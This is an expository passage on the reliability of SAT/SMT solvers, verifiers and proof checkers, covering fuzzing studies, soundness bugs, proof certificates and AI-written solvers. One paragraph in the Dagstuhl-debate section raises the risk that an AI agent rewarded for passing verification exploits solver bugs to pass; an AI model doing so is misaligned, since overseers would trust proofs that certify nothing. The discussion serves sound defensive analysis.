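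Sometimes no tool connects the proof to the program. Category Labs, which develops blockchain software, first proved a property of a model of its balance checks and only later proved that the real C++ function matched the model. Before that second proof, a mistake in the C++ code would not have affected the first. FlashProve, a system that produces a cryptographic proof of which language model generated a reply, has the same problem. It exists as a paper, a formal protocol in Lean and running code, and its developers do not promise that all three agree, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Someone has to compare the Lean statements with the paper by hand. The program that generates FlashProve's proofs is not formally verified, so it needs an ordinary code audit.

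## Testing solvers and verifiers for wrong answers

An engineer can describe a system correctly, state the right requirement and still get a wrong answer because the solver has a bug. Solvers and verifiers are large programs under constant development, and researchers look for their bugs by fuzzing, as Google does with open-source libraries. But fuzzing a library mostly reveals crashes, and the most dangerous bugs in a solver make it return a wrong answer without crashing.

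### Solver faults ranked by consequence

The table lists faults from least to most serious, assuming that engineers use the solver during design. In a machine that depends on a solver while moving, a solver crash or time-out could be as dangerous as a wrong answer.

| Fault | What the solver does | Likely consequence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash | Stops with an error | The team loses time |
| Time-out | Returns no answer | The team loses time, or has to simplify the problem |
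| False alarm | Returns "sat" for a formula with no solution | An engineer looks for a violation that does not exist |
| Wrong counterexample | Correctly returns "sat", but with values that do not satisfy the formula | An engineer cannot reproduce a real violation and may dismiss it |
| Wrong "unsat" | Returns "unsat" for a formula that has a solution | A defective component passes verification |

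Crashes are the easiest bugs to find because a tester can recognise one without knowing the right answer. *Crash-free Deductive Verifiers* (2026) uses fuzzing to find them in VerCors, a tool for proving that code meets its specification. The same approach found bugs in the code that Dafny and two other verifiers use to read and translate programs.

A false alarm and a wrong counterexample look the same at first, because in both cases the solver's values fail when the engineer puts them back into the formula. This failure shows that the values are wrong but not whether a violation exists, so the engineer should treat the question as open.

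### From a wrong "unsat" to a false assurance

If a solver wrongly returns "unsat", the verifier that relies on it reports an unsafe program as safe, and the engineer has no counterexample that might raise doubts.

TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes a bug that could have led to such a report. TBTL develops NAVe, a verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which prove a statement without revealing the private data behind it. These programs calculate with whole numbers modulo a very large prime. NAVe passes its formulas to the SMT solver cvc5.

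One part of cvc5 has a shortcut for sums of the form b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + …, which usually represent a number written in binary. If there are n terms and each b is 0 or 1, the sum is at most 2ⁿ − 1, so it can never equal 2ⁿ or more. But cvc5 applied this shortcut without first confirming that each b was 0 or 1. Take the equation

w₁ + 2w₀ = 4

The solver treated the left side as a two-bit number, which cannot exceed 3, and returned "unsat". But nothing restricted w₀ and w₁ to 0 or 1, so w₀ = 2 and w₁ = 0 is a solution.

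The conditions in such a formula must all hold together, so one misjudged equation can make the whole formula "unsat". If a program contained a harmless line that produced this equation, the verifier could have reported any property of the program as proved, including false ones. The usual check for vacuous proofs would expose the problem, because the formula would be "unsat" even without the negated property. The check would not help if the misjudged equation came from the property itself. The fix moved six lines of code, and cvc5's developers accepted it in February 2026.

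### Knowing the right answer without a reference

Testers can easily generate random formulas, but it is hard to know what the solver should answer, a difficulty they call the oracle problem. The simplest approach is to give the same formula to several solvers and, if they disagree, check whether the values returned with a "sat" answer satisfy the formula, as the organisers of the first SAT competitions did.

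*Once4All* (Sun, Yang and Zhou, 2025) compared z3 and cvc5 this way. In earlier attempts to have language models write whole test formulas, about half were invalid. Sun and colleagues instead had GPT-4 read the solvers' documentation once and write small programs that generate pieces of formulas. Their fuzzer takes formulas that have triggered bugs, removes some pieces and fills the gaps with new ones generated by these programs. It can therefore test recently added features without calling the language model again.

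Comparing solvers cannot reveal a mistake that they all share, and it does not work for a feature that only one solver has. For such features, Once4All compares versions of the same solver, which can expose a new bug but not one that every version contains.

Another approach needs only one solver. The tester changes a formula in a way that cannot change its answer. Donaldson explains a method called semantic fusion with two easy formulas:

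x > 0 ∧ x > 1

y < 0 ∧ y < 1

Both have solutions, such as x = 2 and y = −1. The tester now introduces a new variable z = x + y. It follows that x = z − y and y = z − x, so the tester can replace some of the x's and y's and join the two formulas:

x > 0 ∧ z − y > 1 ∧ z − x < 0 ∧ y < 1

The values x = 2, y = −1 and z = 1 satisfy all four conditions, so a solver that returns "unsat" has a bug. The solver now has to reason about x and y together, although they were previously unrelated. A similar construction combines two formulas that have no solution into a third that has none.

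Testers can also build a problem whose answer they already know. Pardalos, Donaldson and colleagues did this in *Who checks the checkers?* for equivalence checkers, commercial tools that prove that a hardware design computes the same results as a specification written in a language like C. Chip designers trust these tools enough to approve designs based on their results. The researchers' fuzzer, Equifuzz, generates a small program with no inputs, which always produces the same number, and runs it to learn the number. It then has the checker compare the program with a trivial hardware design that outputs the same number. The checker should report that the two are equivalent.

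This finds only cases where the checker fails to prove something true. When the checker gave a counterexample rather than just stopping with an error message, Pardalos and colleagues could usually turn the failure into a false proof. In one case, the program's true result was 1, but the checker rejected a design that matched it, giving a counterexample in which the result was −1. When they compared the program with a design that outputs −1, the checker reported that the two were equivalent. A bug that seems only to waste engineers' time can therefore also make the checker approve a faulty design.

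*Testing Program Analyzers and Verifiers* (Christakis, Donaldson and colleagues, 2025), a research seminar report, describes a similar tool for program analyzers, which look for errors in a program without running it. The tool, Minotaur, turns a formula into a C program that can reach an error if and only if the formula has a solution. If the formula has a solution but an analyzer reports that the program is safe, the analyzer is wrong.

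The last approach uses a known solution to guide the changes. Kim, So and Oh (2023), in *DIVER*, give this example:

0 ≤ y ∧ x = 2 + y

One solution is x = 3 and y = 1. DIVER makes random changes to the formula and keeps those that leave this solution valid. For instance, it can replace the first y with (y − 1)/x, which equals 0 for these values, so the formula stays true and the solver must return "sat". Unlike semantic fusion, DIVER has no fixed list of permitted changes.

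Most random changes would spoil the solution, so DIVER first calculates which values each part of the formula can take without spoiling it. Anything that is at least 0 can replace the first y, but whatever replaces x must equal exactly 3. DIVER therefore picks the first y about a thousand times as often as x. Because all its test formulas have solutions, DIVER can find a wrong "unsat" but never a wrong "sat".

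### What the tests found

Interrogation testing, another method in the table, records an analyzer's answers and checks new ones against them. For example, an analyzer that confirms both x > 5 and x < 3 at the same reachable point in a program must be wrong about at least one.

| Test | Programs tested | Bugs reported | Soundness bugs among them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Once4All (Sun and colleagues) | z3 and cvc5 | 45 | 4 |
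| DIVER (Kim and colleagues) | z3, cvc5 and dReal | 25 | 12 |
| Equifuzz (Pardalos and colleagues) | 3 commercial equivalence checkers | 16 | 9 |
| Interrogation testing (Christakis and colleagues) | 8 program analyzers | 24 | 16 |
| Minotaur (Christakis and colleagues) | 11 program analyzers | 30 | not given separately |

Developers confirmed 43 of the bugs that Once4All found and 21 of those that DIVER found. The vendors of two equivalence checkers confirmed 12 of the bugs that Equifuzz found. In seven of these, the checker wrongly reported equivalence, and in the other five it failed to prove a true equivalence. The third vendor had not confirmed the remaining four bugs by the time of publication.

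The last column can't be used to rank the programs by reliability, because the tests were looking for different faults. Sun and colleagues found mostly crashes, 35 in all, and their four soundness bugs may include wrong "sat" answers. All 12 soundness bugs found with DIVER are wrong "unsat" answers, the fault it was designed to find.

Each method also finds bugs that the others miss. Researchers had already tested z3 and cvc5 for years when DIVER found its 25 bugs. Five other fuzzers that started from the same formulas found only seven of them. In one case DIVER used a text function that only cvc5 supports, so comparing solvers could not have exposed the bug. The equivalence checkers' developers had tested individual language features by hand, and all the bugs Equifuzz found came from combinations, usually of two or three operations.

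Solvers still seem to contain many undiscovered bugs. In *Bounded-Exhaustive Subspace Diversification for SMT Solver Testing*, Zheng and Yao (2025) report finding 108 confirmed bugs in z3 and cvc5 by restricting formulas to different parts of their solution space. *Typed Template Fuzzing* (2026) describes a six-month test of solvers, compilers and other programs that found 128 previously unknown bugs. One was a soundness bug in z3 involving a formula that mixed whole-number arithmetic with a cosine.

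A fuzzer's failure to find bugs is weak evidence that a solver is correct. Once4All generated about ten million formulas over its whole campaign. In a separate 24-hour trial, its tests covered less than half the lines of code in either solver, partly because the default settings leave many features switched off.

### Wrong answers from z3 and clasp

In November 2026, Philipp reported several wrong "unsat" answers after comparing solvers with cvc5, with an exhaustive search of small problems, and with verified programs that check solvers' certificates.

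| Solver | What triggers the wrong "unsat" | Does it happen with default settings? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| z3 | A condition on the size of a set joined with itself | Yes |
| z3 | Some problems with whole-number division | No, only with certain options |
| clasp | A rule that offers a choice of facts and also has one of them among its conditions | Yes, but the standard program that prepares clasp's input avoids this form |

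The first defect appears in a tiny problem. A set B must contain 0, all its members must come from {0, 1, 2, 3}, and the union of B with itself must have four members. The union of a set with itself is the same set, so B = {0, 1, 2, 3} is a solution, but z3 returned "unsat", meaning that no solution exists. This happened in every version Philipp tried, including one with recent fixes for other bugs in the same feature.

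The division defect affects formulas such as "x is between −4 and 4, and dividing x by 5 and then by 2 does not give 0". In the standard input language for SMT solvers, −1 divided by 5 rounds down to −1, and so does −1 divided by 2. So x = −1 is a solution, but z3 misses it when the sat.smt option is on.

The clasp defect can also make the solver report a solution as optimal when a better one exists. In one example, clasp found the better solution under a different setting. An engineer using clasp to choose the cheapest adequate set of security measures might therefore get a set that is adequate but needlessly expensive.

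Philipp reported the defects to the maintainers on 18 November. By 21 November, clasp's maintainers had fixed both defects reported to them, and z3's maintainers had closed all three reports, two of them with a fix.

Two other solvers, Boolector and Bitwuzla, shared a mistake in how they read definitions. The input language lets an author define several names at once, and no definition in the group may refer to the others. Both solvers allowed such references, which could change a formula's meaning and lead to a wrong "unsat". Someone who compared only these two solvers, which have developers in common, might have seen them agree on the wrong answer. A later version of Bitwuzla fixes the mistake, but Boolector is no longer maintained.

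### The Dagstuhl debate

In June 2025, participants in a seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany, debated whether fuzzing analyzers and verifiers to find obscure bugs before users do is worthwhile. John Regehr of the University of Utah argued for it and Donaldson argued against it, although Donaldson had helped to build Equifuzz. Christakis and colleagues record the arguments.

The case against points out that software also depends on specifications, libraries, compilers and operating systems, any of which may be more likely to fail. For a verifier bug to cause serious harm, five things have to happen together:

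1. The verifier has a bug.
2. The user's program has a bug.
3. The verifier's bug hides the program's bug.
4. Tests and reviews miss the program's bug too.
5. The program's bug causes a serious failure in use.

The sceptics thought this combination improbable and cited a Dafny bug that seemed too obscure to matter in practice. They added that fuzzing takes continuing work as tools change, and that developers may not act on the bug reports.

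One fault in a verifier can affect many programs at once. Amazon's systems handle billions of queries a day that depend on such tools, and nobody can predict which bugs users will encounter. Verifiers will matter more if programmers increasingly prove programs correct instead of testing them. Compilers used to be unreliable, which suggests that basic tools should be tested early.

The five conditions are useful for thinking about the risk, but the risk is larger than they make it seem. Given the fuzzing results, the first condition almost certainly holds for any large solver, and the second is the reason for using a verifier. The other conditions are not independent. A team that trusts a proof may run fewer tests, which makes the fourth more likely.

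Someone can also bring about the third condition deliberately. Pardalos and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit a bug in an equivalence checker to get a malicious change into a chip. Philipp points out that an AI agent rewarded for passing verification has a strong incentive to find bugs in the solver. A bug that a human programmer would almost never hit by accident could then be the agent's easiest way to pass.

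Developers often respond to bug reports better than the sceptics feared. They fixed 40 of the 43 confirmed bugs that Once4All found. By the time Kim and colleagues published, developers had fixed 14 of the 15 bugs the team found in cvc5, but none of the eight in z3. At the seminar, some participants said that the developers of the programming language Kotlin had prioritised newly introduced bugs over older ones, even when the older ones affected soundness.

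### How often users would meet these bugs

None of these tests measured how often bugs give real users wrong answers. Many of the bugs affect only options or versions that few people use. Of DIVER's 25 bugs, 17 appeared only with non-default options. Most of the Once4All bugs existed only in development versions of the solvers. None of the SMT defects Philipp found could affect the 3,726 queries in Philipp's own project. Donaldson, who still works on such testing, was "not fully sold" on the danger in 2026.

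The best counterexample is the cvc5 bug, which TBTL found while trying out its verifier on a collection of programs, not while fuzzing the solver. At least one other verifier used the same part of cvc5. The set defect in z3 appears with default settings. Three of the z3 bugs that Once4All found had been in releases for more than six years.

A lack of complaints from users is weak evidence that a solver is correct. Staff at the Boston hospital complained quickly about unnecessary alerts but never about missing alerts, and a wrong "unsat" is just as easy to miss. A bug may survive for six years because nobody encounters it or because nobody notices its effects.

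The risk is therefore probably low for an engineer who uses a released solver with default settings on long-established theories such as integer arithmetic. It is higher with new or specialised features. Eleven of the Once4All bugs involved theories that were new or specific to one solver, and the worst defects in z3 and cvc5 described here were in specialised theories for sets and modular arithmetic.

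An engineer who needs such a feature can run the final safety queries on a second solver from different developers, or on a separate algorithm within the same solver. For instance, cvc5 has another method for modular arithmetic. Keeping the queries also lets the team rerun them when the developers announce a fix for a soundness bug.

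## Obtaining a certificate for a solver's answer and checking it

Running a query on a second solver helps only if the two solvers do not share a bug. With a certificate, an engineer can accept "unsat" without trusting any solver, because a small proof checker tests each step of the reasoning recorded in it. If the solver parsed the problem correctly, a wrong "unsat" must depend on a faulty step, which a correct checker rejects.

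The alternative is to prove the solver itself correct. Darbari, Fischer and Marques-Silva (2009), in *Industrial-Strength Formally Certified SAT Solving*, explain that this had limited success because the optimisations that make modern solvers fast are very hard to reason about, and each new version of the solver needs a new proof. A checker is comparatively simple, and one checker works for every solver that writes the agreed format. Darbari and colleagues used the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq, to develop a verified checker, SHRUTI, which runs as an ordinary program without the proof assistant.

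### A certificate with two steps

The four contradictory requirements for the plant with two pumps make a formula small enough to check by hand:

1. x ∨ y
2. x ∨ ¬y
3. ¬x ∨ y
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y

A certificate can prove that no setting satisfies all four by adding two clauses:

- Clause 5 is x, and it follows from clauses 1 and 2.
- Clause 6 is the empty clause, and it follows from clauses 5, 3 and 4.

The empty clause has no entries, so nothing can make it true. Once the certificate derives it, the formula has no solution.

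To check clause 5, the checker assumes the opposite, that x is false. Clause 1 then forces y to be true. Clause 2 requires x or ¬y, and both are now false. The assumption leads to a contradiction, so x must be true. The checker has nothing to assume for clause 6. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and clause 4 fails.

Every deduction here uses propagation, also called unit propagation, the rule that solved the first railway query. Propagation involves no guessing, so a step can be easy to check even if the solver searched for hours to find it. Every clause that a solver learns from a conflict can be checked this way, so the solver can produce a basic certificate by printing its learned clauses in order.

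### DRAT and LRAT

The two main certificate formats for SAT solvers are DRAT and LRAT. In both, 1 stands for x, 2 for y, a minus sign means "not", and 0 ends a list.

| Step | DRAT | LRAT |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x is true | 1 0 | 5 1 0 1 2 0 |
| Contradiction | 0 | 6 0 5 3 4 0 |

A DRAT line contains only the new clause. An LRAT line also starts with the clause's number and ends with hints, which list the clauses to use, in order. The top LRAT line means "clause 5 is x; use clauses 1 and 2".

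A DRAT checker has to find the relevant clauses itself. That is trivial with four clauses, but a single step in a large certificate may take thousands of propagations, and the checker has to search the formula for each. An LRAT checker follows the hints instead of searching, which makes it simple enough to verify in a proof assistant. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) describes two verified checkers, one in Coq and one in ACL2.

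Solver developers find DRAT easy to support, which *The DRAT format and DRAT-trim checker* (Heule, 2016) lists as one of the format's design goals. A common arrangement therefore uses three programs. The solver writes DRAT, an unverified tool such as drat-trim works out the hints and writes LRAT, and a verified checker tests the LRAT proof. Nobody needs to trust the tool in the middle, because wrong hints only make the final check fail.

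The solver CaDiCaL now writes certificates directly in the LRAT format with little overhead, although Cruz-Filipe and colleagues had expected this to slow solvers down significantly. For *Happy Ending* (2024), which proves a theorem about empty hexagons in sets of 30 points, CaDiCaL sent its certificate straight to a verified checker while still solving, so nobody had to store the enormous file.

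Both formats allow two more kinds of step. A deletion discards a clause that the proof no longer needs, to save memory. It requires no check, because removing a clause cannot make a solvable formula unsolvable. The other kind, resolution asymmetric tautology (RAT), adds a clause that does not follow from the formula but cannot remove its last solution. For instance, a solver may add the clause z ∨ x, where z is a new variable. Any solution to the old formula still works if z is set to true. Some of the best solving techniques depend on RAT steps.

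### Certificates for arithmetic

Suppose the pumps draw a and b kilowatts. The supply allows at most 10 kilowatts in total, and each kilowatt moves 2 litres of coolant per second, of which the plant needs at least 24:

a + b ≤ 10

2a + 2b ≥ 24

An SMT solver reports "unsat". Its certificate is a pair of numbers, 2 and 1, called Farkas coefficients. The checker rewrites the second inequality as −2a − 2b ≤ −24, multiplies each inequality by its coefficient and adds the results:

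(2a + 2b) + (−2a − 2b) ≤ 20 − 24

0 ≤ −4

The resulting statement is false, so the two requirements cannot both hold. The checker only has to confirm that no coefficient is negative, that the variables cancel, and that the remaining statement is false. By Farkas's lemma, suitable coefficients exist whenever a set of linear inequalities has no solution in real numbers. According to *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025), checking time grows linearly with the size of the problem and the coefficients. If the coefficients are exact fractions, rounding errors inside the solver cannot affect the verdict.

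Certificates for constraints over whole numbers need extra rules. No whole number satisfies 0 < n < 1, but Farkas coefficients cannot refute it because one half does satisfy it. The certificate has to include a step that rounds the bounds.

An SMT solver also rewrites the formula before it starts solving, introduces new names, and replaces statements beginning "for every" with particular instances. A mistake in any of these can produce a wrong "unsat", so the certificate must justify all of them. RAT steps are no longer safe, because they rely on changing a variable's value freely, and in an SMT formula the variable may stand for "t ≥ 120", which cannot be true while "t < 90" is.

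Support for certificates is much less mature for SMT than for SAT. Philipp notes that existing checkers either are unverified and skip some steps, or cover only part of a solver's reasoning. The rules of SMT-COMP (2026), the annual competition for SMT solvers, list five tracks, none of them for certificates.

### Certificates for the best solution and for answer sets

When a solver reports that a solution has the minimum objective value c, anyone can check that the solution is valid and has value c. The claim that no solution has a lower value is another "unsat" result, so it needs a certificate.

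The Pseudo-Boolean Competition (2026) reports how many problems solvers settled with and without certificates. Its problems have true-or-false variables with whole-number weights, as in 3x + 2y ≥ 4. On 585 optimisation problems, the best certifying solver, roundingsat-opt, settled 321 without writing certificates and 318 while writing them. The checking tools, which include a verified checker, confirmed 317 of its answers. Certification therefore reduced this solver's total only slightly, although the overall winner, which did not compete for certified answers, settled 369.

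Storage was a bigger problem, because the solvers generated more than 5 terabytes of certificates and the organisers had to write a file system that compressed them on the fly. In categories without certificates, the organisers check an "unsat" answer only by seeing whether another solver found a solution. The Pseudo-Boolean Competition's *PB'26 competition WBO* (2026) warns that such an answer "is not reliable".

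Certificates for answer-set solvers must also handle circular support. In the example where a high salary and an education depend only on each other, the certificate lists both facts, and the checker confirms that no rule supports either of them from outside the pair. Philipp's AI agents added such certificates to clingo, an answer-set system built on the solver clasp, and writing the certificates increased solving time by about 16%.

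### Competition rules since 2011

Competitions did much to spread certificates among SAT solvers. The SAT Competition (2011) had a separate track for certified "unsat" answers, and SAT Competition's *Certified UNSAT* (2014) made DRAT the only format accepted in that track. Certificates are now compulsory in the main track, and under SAT Competition's *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a single wrong certificate disqualifies a solver. Entrants choose among several sets of checking tools, which SAT Competition's *Output Format* describes as pipelines of verified checkers.

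In SAT Competition 2025, a solver had 5,000 seconds per problem and the checking tools had 45,000. If the tools ran out of time, the problem counted as unsolved. *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025) reports that in practice checking took roughly as long as solving, and that LRAT checking was much faster.

The fastest solvers are still exempt from the rule. According to SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks*, solvers whose techniques do not yet support certificates can enter an experimental track, and solvers that use many processor cores need to supply evidence only for "sat". In 2026 the winner of the main track solved 276 problems within 5,000 seconds each. Mallob, running on 32 cores, solved 300 within 1,000 seconds each, as SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports. SAtRes, the research group behind Mallob, also entered a version that checked its reasoning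 as it ran, which did considerably worse but also used a different underlying solver.

The group has since helped build a formally verified version of this real-time checking. SAtRes' *FMCAD'26* (2026) reports that it takes less than 20% more running time than unverified real-time checking. Engineers who need both speed and assurance may soon be able to get both, but for now they should ask whether a parallel solver's "unsat" came with a certificate.

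### Certificates for neural network verification

Neural network verifiers, like solvers, are hard to prove correct. Komendantskaya (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, considers it close to infeasible for a mature verifier, because it is a large library that runs on several platforms. The verifier Marabou can instead produce a certificate, a tree of case splits with Farkas coefficients at the end of each branch.

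For the small network with output y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and x between −1 and 1, the certificate shows that y > 1 is impossible in both cases:

- If x ≥ 0, then y = x and x ≤ 1. Adding these to −y < −1 gives 0 < 0.
- If x ≤ 0, then y = −x and −x ≤ 1. Adding these to −y < −1 again gives 0 < 0.

The checker does both additions and confirms that the two cases cover every x.

Marabou's first checker was an unverified C++ program that used rounded arithmetic, so it could make the same kinds of mistake as the verifier. Other researchers then wrote a checker in Imandra, a theorem prover with exact arithmetic, and proved it correct. Komendantskaya calls it the first certified proof checker for neural network verification.

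These certificates can be extremely large, because verifying a network may require a huge number of case splits. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents methods for removing facts that the verifier learned but the proof does not need. The best method made certificates 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%, while adding 7–20% to the verification time.

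Some verifiers save time by analysing a simplified version of the network, but existing certificates do not support this. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a certificate with two parts, a proof that the property holds for the simplified network and a proof that the simplified network allows for everything the original can do. *TorchLean* (2026) uses Lean to check the bounds and certificates that outside verifiers such as α,β-CROWN export, so that users do not have to trust those verifiers.

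A certificate can be valid for a slightly different network from the one in use. Rounding is one cause. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) points out another, which is that the standard file formats for networks and their properties have no formally defined meaning. The network format's documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image classifiers, in a single sentence with no mathematics. Two programs can therefore interpret the same file differently, and no checker can determine which interpretation is right.

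### Solvers written by AI

Certificates also let engineers use solvers whose code nobody has reviewed. In *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025), AI agents improved five SAT solvers from the 2024 competition until they outperformed the 2025 winners. Developers of conventional solvers also rely on AI more than they used to. *Sundance* (2026), which presents an SMT solver for program verification, reports that the solver's developers used very little AI-generated code in 2025 but found AI tools significantly more helpful from about March 2026.

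*The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* describes a coding agent that wrote SAT solvers from scratch for each of 189 families of formulas, at an average cost of $37 per solver. Many of these solvers work out what problem the formula came from and solve that problem directly. One recognises formulas about placing rooks on a chessboard and proves them unsatisfiable by showing that they require more rooks than the rows can hold.

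On average, the specialised solvers were 12 times as fast as the best of four competition winners, but only 5 times as fast when the researchers included the time to check certificates. In one family, a solver that was 917 times as fast without checking became more than three times slower with it, because its certificate was quick to write but took very long to check.

The researchers also ran each solver on families it was not built for, and the checking tools rejected answers from seven combinations of solver and family. One rejection exposed a bug in the solver, which read long lines in 64-kilobyte pieces and lost any minus sign that fell at the end of a piece, turning "not x" into "x". Few testers would think to try such an input. In the other six cases, the certificates were valid, but the tools rejected them because dpr-trim, an unverified tool that prepares certificates for the verified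 checker, mishandled clauses with repeated entries. This bug did not cause the tools to accept any wrong answers.

Getting a solver to produce certificates can be harder for an AI system than writing the solver. In *LLM2SMT* (2026), a coding agent built an SMT solver with no human-written code, and the solver handled nearly as many problems in one theory as z3 and cvc5. The most difficult part was producing certificates that Lean would accept, which took significant human guidance, and the solver still fails to produce valid ones for some problems. For safety work, an "unsat" from such a solver should count as no answer unless it comes with a certificate that passes the check.

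### Philipp's verified checkers

Philipp's project combines AI-written software with certificates for SAT, SMT and answer-set solvers. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but AI agents wrote all the code and proofs, which no person reviewed.

For nearly every certificate format, the agents built two checkers. They first defined in Isabelle what a valid certificate is, proved that if a certificate is accepted, the solver's claim is true, and had Isabelle generate a slow reference checker. They then wrote a fast checker in Rust and verified it with Verus, a tool for proving Rust programs correct. The exception is a set of queries about fixed-width integers and floating-point numbers, which has only one checker.

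Verus relies on z3, so the fast checkers at first depended on the very solver they were meant to remove the need to trust. To fix this, the agents extended z3 to write certificates and checked every answer z3 gave during Verus's verification of the checkers. The argument is not circular, because the reference checkers do not depend on Verus.

The project certified all 3,726 queries that Verus sent to z3 for the three fast checkers and 17 small example programs. Both SMT checkers accepted 3,710, and the single integer and floating-point checker accepted the other 16. Another program confirmed that Verus had produced the intended queries, but it checked only the last stage of Verus's translation.

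| Software that Verus verified | Queries | Time for Verus | Time to check certificates and translation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer-set checker | 1,944 | 75 s | 545 s |
| SMT checker | 1,394 | 1,291 s | 743 s |
| LRAT checker | 195 | 18 s | 32 s |
| 17 example programs | 193 | 21 s | 26 s |
| Total | 3,726 | 1,405 s | 1,345 s |

In total, checking took about as long as the original verification, but the ratio varied widely. For the answer-set checker, checking took seven times as long. All the times were measured on one laptop that was also doing other work.

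For answer sets, the agents ran clingo 16,015 times on about 3,400 programs with 100 combinations of options. In 322 runs, clingo wrote no certificate because the certificate format did not support the options used. Both checkers accepted the certificates from 15,662 of the remaining 15,693 runs, and the other 31 runs produced no valid certificate.

On large certificates, some over 4 gigabytes, Philipp's fast verified LRAT checker matched the speed of the quickest unverified checker when both used one thread. With eight threads, it took 38% of the unverified checker's time. It was about eight times as fast as cake_lpr, an established verified checker. However, cake_lpr's correctness proof covers its machine code, while Philipp's checker relies on the Rust compiler being correct.

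The method covered all 3,726 queries, but it may not cover other software. The 20 example programs were Philipp's own, and the agents designed the format around them. Queries about text strings, for example, remain uncertified. Before the answer-set certificates begin, another program replaces the variables in the rules with particular values, and nothing certifies that step.

People still have to read about 2,500 lines of Isabelle specifications and a similar number of lines restating them for Verus, far fewer than the roughly 130,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust that the agents wrote. Almost all the agents used the same AI model, so two checkers written by separate agents may reflect the same misunderstanding. In Philipp's tests with planted defects, the verified checkers rejected every false certificate, but the ordinary tools that enforced the agents' working rules missed several defects.

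### False certificates and the wrong problem

Using a checker is not enough if the checker has bugs. Philipp found three unverified ones that accepted "proofs" that a satisfiable formula has no solution. The simplest case is

(x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ y)

which is true whenever y is. The checker lrat-check accepted a certificate for it with a single line, which declared a contradiction and gave no hints at all. It should have required the hints to lead to a contradiction. Another checker, lrat-trim, accepted a false proof that used the clause x ∨ ¬x as a hint, although this clause is always true and forces nothing.

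A bug in drat-trim made it treat numbers with a leading zero as octal (base 8), so it read "−010" as −8 instead of −10. If a formula required variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false (written as "−010"), drat-trim found a contradiction about variable 8 that wasn't there. The bug is harmless if drat-trim only prepares hints for a verified checker that reads the original formula correctly, but it matters to anyone who relies on drat-trim's verdict alone.

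By 21 November 2026, lrat-trim's maintainer had confirmed the defect in the released version and said the development version already rejected the false proof. Philipp had received no answer about drat-trim or lrat-check, although someone had reported the lrat-check bug earlier and proposed a fix.

A verified checker can also accept a valid certificate for the wrong problem. SMT solvers let an engineer add an assumption, ask a question and then withdraw the assumption. Philipp gave Sundance a script that assumes x = 1, withdraws this assumption, and then requires x = 2. The correct answer is "sat", with x = 2. Sundance ignored the withdrawal, answered "unsat", and wrote a certificate that x cannot equal both 1 and 2. Philipp's verified LRAT checker accepted the certificate because its reasoning is correct. Sundance's maintainers plan a fix.

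Darbari and colleagues described a simpler form of this problem in 2009. As far as they knew, most checkers did not confirm that the clauses used in a certificate came from the problem the user submitted, and SHRUTI offered this test only as an option. Philipp's SMT checkers read the original script directly, including its temporary assumptions, and accept a certificate only if every assumption it uses is still in force. An engineer setting up a checker should give it the original problem file, not a version translated by the solver.

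## Judging the proof checker itself

A verified certificate checker, such as one for LRAT, has a correctness proof that a proof assistant has checked. If the proof assistant accepts invalid proofs, the certificate checker may be wrong. Someone could verify the proof assistant in a second proof assistant, but then the second one would need checking. Logic alone cannot end this regress, so engineers limit the problem by keeping the last program in the chain small, having other people write separate versions of it, and trying hard to break it.

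### Small kernels

Most of a proof assistant's code helps people find proofs. *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*, from the university course Peano Lab, compares two designs that keep that code out of the trusted base. In Isabelle, a theorem is a protected kind of value that only a small set of inference functions can create, so every search procedure has to use those functions. In Lean and Rocq, the search procedures write out the whole proof as a formal expression, which the kernel then checks. A second program can check the same expression later, which makes independent kernels for Lean possible. In either design, a mistake in an inference function or in the kernel can still let a false theorem through.

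A kernel described as small can still have many lines of code. In a February 2025 discussion on the Zulip Chat Archive, the mathematician Floris van Doorn guessed that Lean's official kernel has about 20,000 lines, with no sharp boundary between the kernel and the rest. That would be more than twice as long as the C code of seL4.

Several things outside the kernel also have to be right:

| Part of the trusted base | How it can mislead |
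| --- | --- |
| Parser and display | The screen shows a different statement from the one the kernel checked |
| Definitions | A theorem about "safe" states is true, but the definition of "safe" is wrong |
| Compiler and runtime | The kernel's source code is right, but the running program behaves differently |
| Arithmetic library | The kernel uses it for large numbers and gets a wrong result |
| Stored proof files | A damaged or forged file changes what the checker reads |

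Schmalz gave an extreme example on the Isabelle mailing list of how a proof checker's output can be misleading even when its inference functions work perfectly. A user can configure Isabelle's parser to read "False" as "True", after which Isabelle appears to prove "False".

### Why one proof of False is enough

No sound system can prove "False". If a kernel accepts a proof of it, a user can prove anything else in a few more steps. Suppose the kernel accepts both P and ¬P. From P, we can derive P ∨ Q for any statement Q. Since ¬P rules out P, Q must hold. The kernel would therefore accept both "the robot always stops in time" and "the robot never stops in time".

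If the kernel is faulty, its acceptance of a proof is no longer evidence for the theorem. Theorems already proved do not become false, and most of their proofs probably never use the faulty part. But nobody can tell which ones do until someone reruns them on a repaired kernel.

### The bugs of 2026

In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, with help from human experts, found seven proofs of False in Rocq. It also found some in independent Lean checkers, but none in Lean's official kernel. Rocq checked Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries and the proofs behind several certificate checkers, so the reliability of those results depends partly on which version of Rocq checked them.

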